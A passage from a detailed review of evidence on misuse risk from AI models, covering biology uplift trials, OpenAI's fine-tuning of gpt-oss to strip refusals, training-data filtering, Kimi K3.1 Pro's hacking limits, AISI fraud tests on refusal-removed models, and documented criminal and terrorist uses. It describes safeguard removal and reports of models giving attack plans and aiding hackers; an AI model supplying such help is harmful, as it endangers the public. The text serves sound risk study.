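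Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to just over 17 per cent with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this slightly overstates the improvement because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The improvement is still large, though novices with models got most of the answers wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without a model and 27.7 per cent with one, compared with 22 per cent for experts. But on most of the tasks, the best models did better alone than novices did with their help, presumably because some participants overruled correct answers or asked poor questions.

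Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the internet-only group scored 58 per cent and the group with models scored 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that much of a model's help comes from finding such a paper. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

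The study has other weaknesses. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned each time. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and some had experience testing AI models, which an ordinary novice would lack. A few also found published test questions online. These weaknesses probably do not explain a jump from 5 to 28 per cent on the virology test, whose questions are not public, but they make the exact size of the effect uncertain.

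### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants could work in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

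The participants had five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters the companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

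The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people in the group with models reached 21 of them. Anyone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones, however, so the 21 results are not independent evidence.

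Bad advice from the models partly explains the small effect. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so participants asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A better model could remove these errors, but it could not so easily make up for the participants' lack of manual skill, which was also an obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

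AISI has reported more success in the laboratory. In its internal studies, novices with a model could complete hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between heavier use and success in growing cells. AISI gave no success rate for people without a model, so its finding does not show how much the model contributed. The heavier users may also have succeeded because they were more persistent.

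### What "no significant effect" means

The trial's main result was not statistically significant (a result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce it). Some people read that as evidence that models do not help novices in the laboratory. Others reply that the trial was too small to detect an effect.

The trial's planning figures support the second view. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of people to finish without a model and 40.4 per cent with one, a ratio of about 2.15. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that forecasters surveyed beforehand also expected too much, predicting 12 per cent without a model and 27 per cent with one. The survey covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 people with strong records in forecasting. So few people finished the trial that the confidence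 interval, which runs up to 2.62, includes the effect that Hong and colleagues had designed it to find.

They estimate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a new trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

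The result does rule out some of the more alarming possibilities, such as mid-2025 models turning most beginners into competent virologists. Even at the top of the interval, only about 17 per cent of novices with models would have finished, and they had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory with the materials at hand. A real weapon-maker would also have to find the laboratory and the materials.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend without statistical significance. The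 results most likely reflect a modest benefit, but there may be no benefit.

The laboratory trial and the computer studies are consistent with each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials that recruit only novices miss some of the people institutes should worry about most.

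More randomised controlled trials (RCTs) would help, but they are slow. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the Active Site trial, recommends starting a new trial every six months and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Governments can commission trials from outside organisations. AISI paid RAND to run a randomised trial on hacking with 157 people, which ended in January 2026 (RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

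The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This could pay for much larger trials, though most of the money would come from companies whose models the lab may study.

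### Applying the results to open-weight models

All the models in the Active Site trial and the main ones in the study by Zhang and colleagues were closed, but there are still good reasons to apply the results to open-weight models. Hong and colleagues tested models without the companies' filters, which are also absent from a private copy of an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, but 89.6 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past them. People in both studies therefore mostly got the help the models could give.

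The newest model in the laboratory trial dated from August 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Someone with today's best open-weight models could therefore probably get at least as much general scientific help as the novices in that trial, and perhaps fewer wrong answers.

That comparison is based on programming, mathematics and general science, so it is less certain for virology. An institute could test this directly by giving an open-weight model the Virology Capabilities Test and having specialists check the accuracy of its answers to the BioTIER prompts. Neither test would take eight weeks in a laboratory. To learn whether novices could use those answers, the institute would still need to run a new trial and decide whether to give them the model as released or a copy with the refusals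 removed.

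## Testing what a model can do after its safeguards are removed

Institutes usually test an open-weight model as its developer published it, but people who misuse it can change it first. They can remove its refusals or, with more money and skill, train it to get better at a dangerous task. A test of the published version therefore gives only a lower bound on what people can get the model to do.

Testing a model with its safeguards in place can greatly understate what it can do once they are removed. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, and it scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and added practice in biology, it scored higher than human experts, who got about 20 per cent.

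In a worst-case test, evaluators alter the model as a capable attacker might and then measure what it can do. The result is closer to the model's maximum capability, though an attacker with better data or methods could still exceed the measured result.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

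The researchers, all OpenAI employees, trained one copy for biology and another for hacking. They wanted to see whether either would reach "High", OpenAI's internal label for a model that significantly increases the risk of severe harm. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so the researchers used it for comparison.

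The model's refusals were easy to remove. Afterward, it refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general science questions.

In biology, the altered version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other tests. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. It was generally more capable than three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But at least one of them already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss on most of the tests.

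The hacking results barely changed. The original gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error and left it below o3. Neither version could complete a simulated network attack without hints. They mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Someone could make that many attempts while privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably set off an alarm first inside a live network.

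Further training can improve hacking ability a lot, as GLM-5.3's large gains over GLM-5.2 show. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively on similar tasks before the study, which probably left less room for improvement.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues also warned about relying on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little.

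### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), the reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

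The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. For example, it added training data on finding faults in laboratory instructions and wrote a new test on the same subject, with answers that were not online. One urgent recommendation it rejected was to use stronger testing software in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in some of its tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest. That may be right, but the reviewers could not check it without the altered model.

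SecureBio tested the altered model on four automated tests, where it scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio also did longer tasks and manual testing, and Agarwal and colleagues report that it found the model less reliable than o3 overall. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI made those comparisons itself. The finding that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download depends heavily on OpenAI's own comparisons with those two models.

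One weakness in the comparison supports OpenAI's conclusion. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses could have hidden some of the danger. The training sets were small, the testing software was simple, and nobody trained gpt-oss on the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

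A more basic problem is that OpenAI chose the imagined attacker, most of the tests and the danger threshold, then made the final judgement on a product it wanted to release. It sensibly kept the altered weights private, so outsiders can check the result only by repeating the training. They can attempt this because the original weights are public, but few have the money and none have OpenAI's internal training software.

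*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a published test of what the model could do if someone altered it to cause harm. Six of the ten documents mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in a few sentences. Developers may have run tests they did not report. The survey ended in October 2025, so it does not cover the newer Chinese models.

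### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If users can undo refusals, a developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. AISI did the work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, and seven of the ten researchers had posts at AISI.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One model learned from all the available text. For the others, the researchers removed documents on subjects related to biological weapons, such as the genetic modification of dangerous viruses. The strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two keywords from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless.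 This filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany more dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing at random. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

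The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge the filtered models lacked by training them on about 300 million tokens of biology text for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models largely resisted this, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled one of the strongest of these added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

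Each attempt at ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do a hundred steps could do thousands more for little extra money. They think finding good training material may be the harder part. The biology text they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous information would require scarcer expertise. Nobody has measured how much the need for such material would slow an attacker. The researchers also describe their attempts as a lower bound, since other methods might recover more.

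Models trained on the filtered data showed no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the filters also removed many harmless documents, which could have effects that standard tests don't measure. The models were also far smaller and weaker than the ones institutes worry about.

Filtering does not help when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models summaries of scientific papers that contained the answers, and the models answered well. A user could do the same by connecting the model to a search engine. They point out that this user could also read the papers directly, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because experts search more effectively than beginners and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test in a large model. An additional safeguard stopped the models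 from using the summaries, but it failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined the summaries with further training.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text without reliably preventing toxic answers. A model needs precise knowledge to help with a virus but almost none to write an abusive message.

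Filtering had less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn a subject from half the material. Casper and colleagues think the result may depend on how thoroughly a developer filters, but developers rarely publish enough detail to check this.

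### How the research reached AISI's advice

The UK AI Security Institute used the *Deep Ignorance* results almost immediately. Its 2025 guidance for developers and others, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, rates a range of measures based on its researchers' best guesses. The guidance lists two measures among the most important: careful selection of training data to reduce the danger, and full-access audits to measure it before a developer decides whether to publish the model.

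In a full-access audit, testers get the model itself and can alter it. Most outside testers of a closed model can only send it requests and read the answers, which reveals little about what it would do after further training. AISI calls worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases.

The advice on training data is reasonable, but it does not independently confirm the research, because AISI staff did much of it. AISI also cited similar work by Anthropic. AISI's summary is slightly more optimistic than the original paper. AISI wrote in a caption that filtering works "without side effects", while O'Brien and colleagues reported only that they saw none on standard tests.

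There has been less research on audits. Casper and colleagues, four of whom worked at AISI, list 16 unsolved problems with making open-weight models safer, and several concern this kind of testing. Researchers don't yet know which of the many ways to alter a model an auditor must try, and small training choices can change the outcome. Researchers also measure an attacker's effort in different ways, such as by number of steps, cost or computing power, so their results are hard to compare. If auditors settled on one narrow test, developers could add a superficial safeguard that passes it but fails against other attacks.

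### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had tried to limit the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro through training. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

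Moonshot's change was more limited than the one O'Brien and colleagues made. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking material from mid-training, which follows a model's first long round of training, and from the later practice tasks. It also built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model probably inherited much of K3's hacking ability.

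On Moonshot's own unpublished test, which involves finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent. A similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5 per cent. The restrictions therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still solved about four problems in five and did better than K3. Moonshot also published some comparisons with other models, which appear in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. The scores are percentages:

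| Model | Weights | Moonshot's test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unrestricted | Unpublished | 90.5 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 85.7 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | – | 100 | 42.4 |

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro beat DeepSeek's model without the restrictions but fell behind it with them. On ExploitBench, however, K3.1 Pro scored 20 points higher than GLM-5.3, which CAISI had called the most capable open-weight model for hacking in September. This is consistent with Moonshot's aim, because closed models score higher still, but K3.1 Pro may have been a large advance for people who can only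 use downloadable models. An ExploitBench score for DeepSeek's model would help to settle whether it was, but Moonshot's table doesn't include one.

For a useful test, outside testers would first have to find a similar drop in score on problems that Moonshot did not write, which requires the unrestricted version that only Moonshot has. They would then need to train the published model on hacking material and record how much effort it took to reach the unrestricted version's score. The restrictions would be a real safeguard if this took a specialist team months, but would deter only people who use the model unmodified if it took a few hours. The testers should also give the model manuals and examples of attacks, since filtering did not prevent the *Deep Ignorance* models from using information supplied in the prompt.

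Nobody appears to have published such a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December 2026. The licence permits one because it lets users modify the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's size is a bigger problem. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, so even running the model requires expensive hardware, and training it requires much more.

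Moonshot's restrictions don't seem to have made K3.1 Pro a poor model for ordinary work. Agent Arena, an outside ranking of how models perform on users' real tasks, put it first among open-weight models, including in programming.

### Altered models in AISI's fraud tests

AISI has itself compared altered open-weight models with other models in research on fraud. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Two were open-weight models from Meta and Mistral that other people had already trained not to refuse. Most of the other 12 were closed.

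The researchers, all AISI staff, worked with police and policy experts on three kinds of crime: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to get money from employees. In each conversation, they sent the model 12 requests covering six stages of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims. Some conversations stated a criminal purpose and others gave an innocent one. There were 20,088 combinations of model, settings and request. Another AI model scored every answer from one to six for how directly a criminal could use it, with four meaning material ready to use.

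Overall, 5.6 per cent of answers scored four or more, meaning they were ready to use. For the two altered models, the figure was 22.5 per cent. Those two models accounted for about one in 15 of the tests, so the rate for the other 12 was probably about 4.4 per cent. This would make the altered models about five times as likely to produce a ready-to-use answer.

The difference was much smaller when the researchers scored how useful the information was compared with an ordinary web search. On this measure, 10.7 per cent of the altered models' answers scored four or more, compared with 7.5 per cent overall. This is consistent with the alteration mainly making the models more willing, not more knowledgeable. A version of Llama 3.1 with only eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, gave the most usable answers. It kept some of its safety training. One of the altered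 models wrote material for a fake dating profile but also advised the user to be honest.

Mai and colleagues did not test the two altered models in their original form, so the study does not isolate the effect of removing refusals. Some of the difference may come from the models themselves. They also did not compare the models with people using a search engine, relying instead on experts' judgement of what a search would find. They used only text, although many frauds now involve fake pictures, voices or video. They concluded that the models gave limited help with these crimes overall, but they had made little effort to get past the safeguards of the unaltered models.

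### Whether institutes should alter models themselves

CAISI tested only the published version of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, not altered ones.

Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would probably have changed little for hacking, since the model never refused the ExploitBench tasks. OpenAI found the same with gpt-oss. But GLM-5.2 does refuse many risky biology questions. A copy with its refusals removed would answer nearly everything, and experts could then check whether the answers were right.

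An institute may also be the only body able to run such a test. OpenAI tested its own model before release, when the results could still affect the decision to release it. Western institutes rarely get to test Chinese models before release, and if the developer publishes no worst-case test, they have to run their own or go without one. Even after a model is released, institutes can use test results to advise hospitals, software companies and police on what to prepare for.

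Cost is a serious argument against full worst-case testing. The attacker in OpenAI's study would spend at least a million dollars on computing, and CAISI's small budget could not cover that for every important model. A cheaper test might miss dangerous capabilities because the testers chose the wrong data or settings, and officials could mistake the result for evidence that the model was safe.

The institute would also create a more dangerous model than the one it set out to test. It would have to keep the weights secure and decide how much to publish, since a detailed account could help attackers remove safeguards themselves. OpenAI dealt with this by describing its methods only in general terms and not releasing the altered models. The institute could do the same, but outside researchers would then have to accept more of its findings without being able to check them.

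A worst-case test that involves expensive training may exaggerate the danger, because few criminals could match OpenAI's resources. Testing a model with its refusals removed doesn't have this problem, since anyone can download such a version. AISI's fraud study shows that an institute can test these versions without having to make them itself. The institute would need to check that removing the refusals had not damaged the model, because a low score might otherwise be misleading.

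There is a strong case for testing a copy of every leading open-weight model with its refusals removed, starting with its abilities in biology. Specialised training is worth the expense mainly when a model is already close to a level of capability that would lead a government to act. AISI and CAISI could share the cost, as they shared the work on Kimi K3.

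## Evidence of misuse that has already happened

Tests of altered open-weight models show what someone could do with them. The institutes also need to know what people actually do with them, which is harder to find out than for closed models.

### How misuse comes to light

When someone misuses a closed model, the developer usually has a record of it. Its software can flag suspicious requests, and its staff can read the conversation, look for related accounts and publish what they find. Much of the public evidence comes from companies' threat reports. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British defence and security think tank, cites three from that year. Google described criminals preparing a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw, and was highly confident that they had used AI to develop the exploit. Anthropic documented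 growing use of models to write malware, steal passwords and extract data. OpenAI disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate the police.

When someone runs a model on a private computer, no company keeps a record of its use, so investigators have to look for other traces. Police may find the model on a seized machine, along with the requests its user made. Analysts who take apart a malicious program may find that it contains instructions for a particular model. Researchers can also scan the internet for unprotected servers and see which models they run. Each method misses a lot. Scans find only servers whose owners left them unprotected, and malware can show signs of AI help without revealing which model the criminals used.

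Even a search of someone's phone or laptop can miss AI-generated material. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, British border officers can scan a device for child abuse images in about 15 seconds, but the scan only detects images already in a police database. It would miss an image that someone had generated at home and never shared. A full forensic examination could find that image, but it takes longer and officers need grounds to seize the device.

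### Sexual-abuse imagery

The clearest record of misuse is for AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, because the image itself is the evidence and analysts can find it without the developer's help. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, is one of only a few organisations licensed to search for such material, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Its analysts follow up reports from the public and search both ordinary websites and the dark web, which people reach with software that hides their identity. The IWF's members include AI developers, though it has criticised companies for launching tools without adequate safeguards.

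The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed 65 per cent of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the other criminal videos it saw. In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images, about 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

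These figures are less reliable as a measure of growth. The UK government counted more than 15,000 images and videos across 2024 and 2025. If it counted the same way as the IWF, the 2024 figure was at least about 7,000, and the total grew by no more than about 15 per cent in 2025. The number of still images would have fallen that year, before rising sharply in 2026. The IWF acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, so some of the increase in videos is probably real.

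The Internet Watch Foundation says offenders still prefer open-source models, which matches what Bengio and colleagues reported. These models run offline, and nobody moderates what people make with them. On the dark web, analysts have seen offenders warn each other against models that run on a company's servers, because the company's records might identify the user. Some forums ban people who use such models. It would be difficult to count exactly how many images each model made, because image files only sometimes record the software used, and users can delete that information.

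The IWF also counts the altered models themselves, and in December 2025 it found 202 on one dark-web forum, including some that offenders had trained to reproduce the faces of known abuse victims and child actors. The government's factsheet on the new law mentions another web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Many of these models are small add-on files for a larger image generator, which makes them easy to share. The IWF believes the true number is much higher, because offenders also exchange models through encrypted networks that it cannot see.

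### How the counts reached UK law

Until recently, a developer in Britain could face prosecution for creating an illegal image even to check a model's safeguards, as PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explained. In November 2025 the government proposed to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to do this testing. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced the plan alongside IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year.

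The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection page. The Act makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. It also lets a minister permit suitable organisations to hold such models for testing. The government's factsheet on the Act presents counts from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as its key statistics. This is unusually direct evidence that outside research influenced a decision, since officials rarely say whose work they relied on.

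The offence does not apply to companies that develop general-purpose image models, so offenders can still legally download these models, though they cannot legally adapt them for abuse. Authorised testing of an original model may also not reveal what it can produce after further training, which is how offenders make many of the specialised versions.

University researchers can't assume that the new defence protects them, because the minister decides which organisations qualify and the announcement mentioned only developers and charities. The law also applies only nationally. No US federal law explicitly criminalises these image generators, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, although US law covers some of the images people make with them.

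The IWF's influence on AISI is harder to trace. The charity cites a 2025 AISI publication on tackling this kind of material, but the citation does not show that the IWF's counts changed what AISI tests.

Researchers still do not know how common image-based abuse is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of preventing it as comparatively mature, and presents the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, slow adoption and safeguards that users can remove. But it still lists measuring the abuse's frequency and its effect on children as a research priority.

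### Counting altered language models

Altered language models are easier to count because people share many of them openly. CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face under the usual label. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who has studied ways to make open-weight models safer, put the number at 15,000 in an October 2026 interview (Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). The number may have grown between the two counts, but Casper may also have used more search terms.

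Both numbers measure supply, and both overstate the variety of models available because people often upload the same altered model several times in different sizes. The label shows what the uploader intended, but the alteration may not have fully worked, as AISI found in its fraud tests.

Download figures are closer to a measure of use, but they are also hard to interpret. One person may download a model repeatedly, and automated software can add to the total without anyone running the model. But a criminal group needs only one download to make copies for all its members. The figures also don't show who downloaded a model or what they did with it. Some people download altered models for fiction, legitimate security work or research.

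The figures can still help an institute decide what to test. If an altered version of a capable new model quickly becomes popular, testers have a good reason to examine it.

### Crime and terrorism

For crimes other than image abuse, the public evidence on open-weight models consists mostly of individual cases. In 2026 a hacker from China allegedly stole data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers using Chinese models, including DeepSeek. The hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, as reported in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Because the hacker used models from different companies, one developer's logs would have recorded only part of the crime. The article does not say whether the hacker ran DeepSeek privately or used an online service.

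The most detailed evidence on terrorism comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher on a Cambridge University programme, conducted with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival group, Islamic State West Africa Province (Ingram, *The handler was the app*). Juelich reports in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that fighters had used leading AI systems since 2023 to plan tactics, study failed attacks and make bombs more lethal. In one case, a commander asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump the trenches around Nigerian army bases. His fighters practised the jump and then captured a base.

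Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the fighters mostly used closed models. Other reported cases also involve closed models. Juelich writes that the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket.

Researchers disagree about how much difference this has made. The Homeland Security Newswire article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* concludes that AI can make some terrorist activities cheaper and faster, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves operational capability. The interviews suggest that small improvements can matter to an organisation that already has weapons and fighters, but former members' accounts can't show how often the advice worked or what the groups would have done without it.

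Evidence on chemical and biological weapons is even scarcer. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that people had consulted AI models about making substances such as ricin in connection with the Red Fort attack in India. The interview does not identify the models.

### Why most documented cases involve closed models

RUSI says that most documented criminal activity so far has involved closed models. One explanation is that criminals actually use open-weight models less, because closed models are usually more capable and work in any web browser. RUSI estimates that the hardware to run a leading open-weight model from July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or at least £31,000 a month to rent. An organised scam network might pay that, but most individual criminals probably would not.

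Juelich's interviews support this explanation because they do not depend on developers' logs. If fighters had mainly used private copies of open-weight models, they could have told her. But some may not have known which model was behind an app, and they were describing a period that began in 2023, when open-weight models were much weaker. Two armed groups in one region may also not be typical of criminals elsewhere.

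The other explanation is that criminals use open-weight models more than the record suggests, but investigators rarely notice. Suppose that nine out of ten documented cases involve closed models, and that misuse of a closed model is ten times as likely to be discovered. Open-weight misuse would then be slightly more common in reality, with ten cases for every nine involving closed models. These numbers are only an illustration. The real detection rates are unknown, so a count of published cases cannot establish which kind of model is misused more.

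The evidence on abusive imagery supports this second explanation. Investigators in that field start from the images and the forums, and they find that offenders prefer open models because no company can monitor their use. Other careful criminals have the same reason to avoid closed models, so the developers' reports may over-represent people who did not worry about being caught.

The comparison has limits, because a leading language model, unlike an image generator, cannot run on an ordinary home computer. But criminals do not always need a leading model, since a small one gave the most usable answers in AISI's fraud tests. They can also rent access to larger models. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five companies that host open-weight models and found that none described a compulsory filter on every request and answer. The companies may do more than they publish, but a host that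 doesn't screen requests is less likely to notice a crime.

Researchers and officials also find more evidence in the areas they examine more closely. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November 2026 that four company-run services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that national security specialists tend to focus on competition between states, leaving AI's role in violence by other groups relatively little studied.

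Each explanation is probably right for different crimes. Open-weight models clearly dominate in abusive imagery, where people can run them cheaply and have strong reasons to hide. For terrorism, the best evidence from outside the developers points to closed models. For fraud and hacking, most of the published evidence comes from companies that see only their own users, so it can't show which kind of model criminals use more.

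To provide better evidence, investigators would need to record which model a criminal used and how they ran it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, recommends that security agencies set up teams to track AI-written exploits, attacks on infrastructure and attempts to use models for weapons. It also recommends that countries report incidents in compatible ways. RUSI urges the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals routinely use such models.

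### Predictions about a first major attack

No major AI-enabled terrorist attack with chemical or biological weapons has happened, so researchers have no record of such attacks to study. They can instead commit to predictions and see whether later events contradict them. Casper, Juelich and others did this in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine a future failure and work out what could have caused it. The researchers examined how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ended with nine falsifiable predictions.

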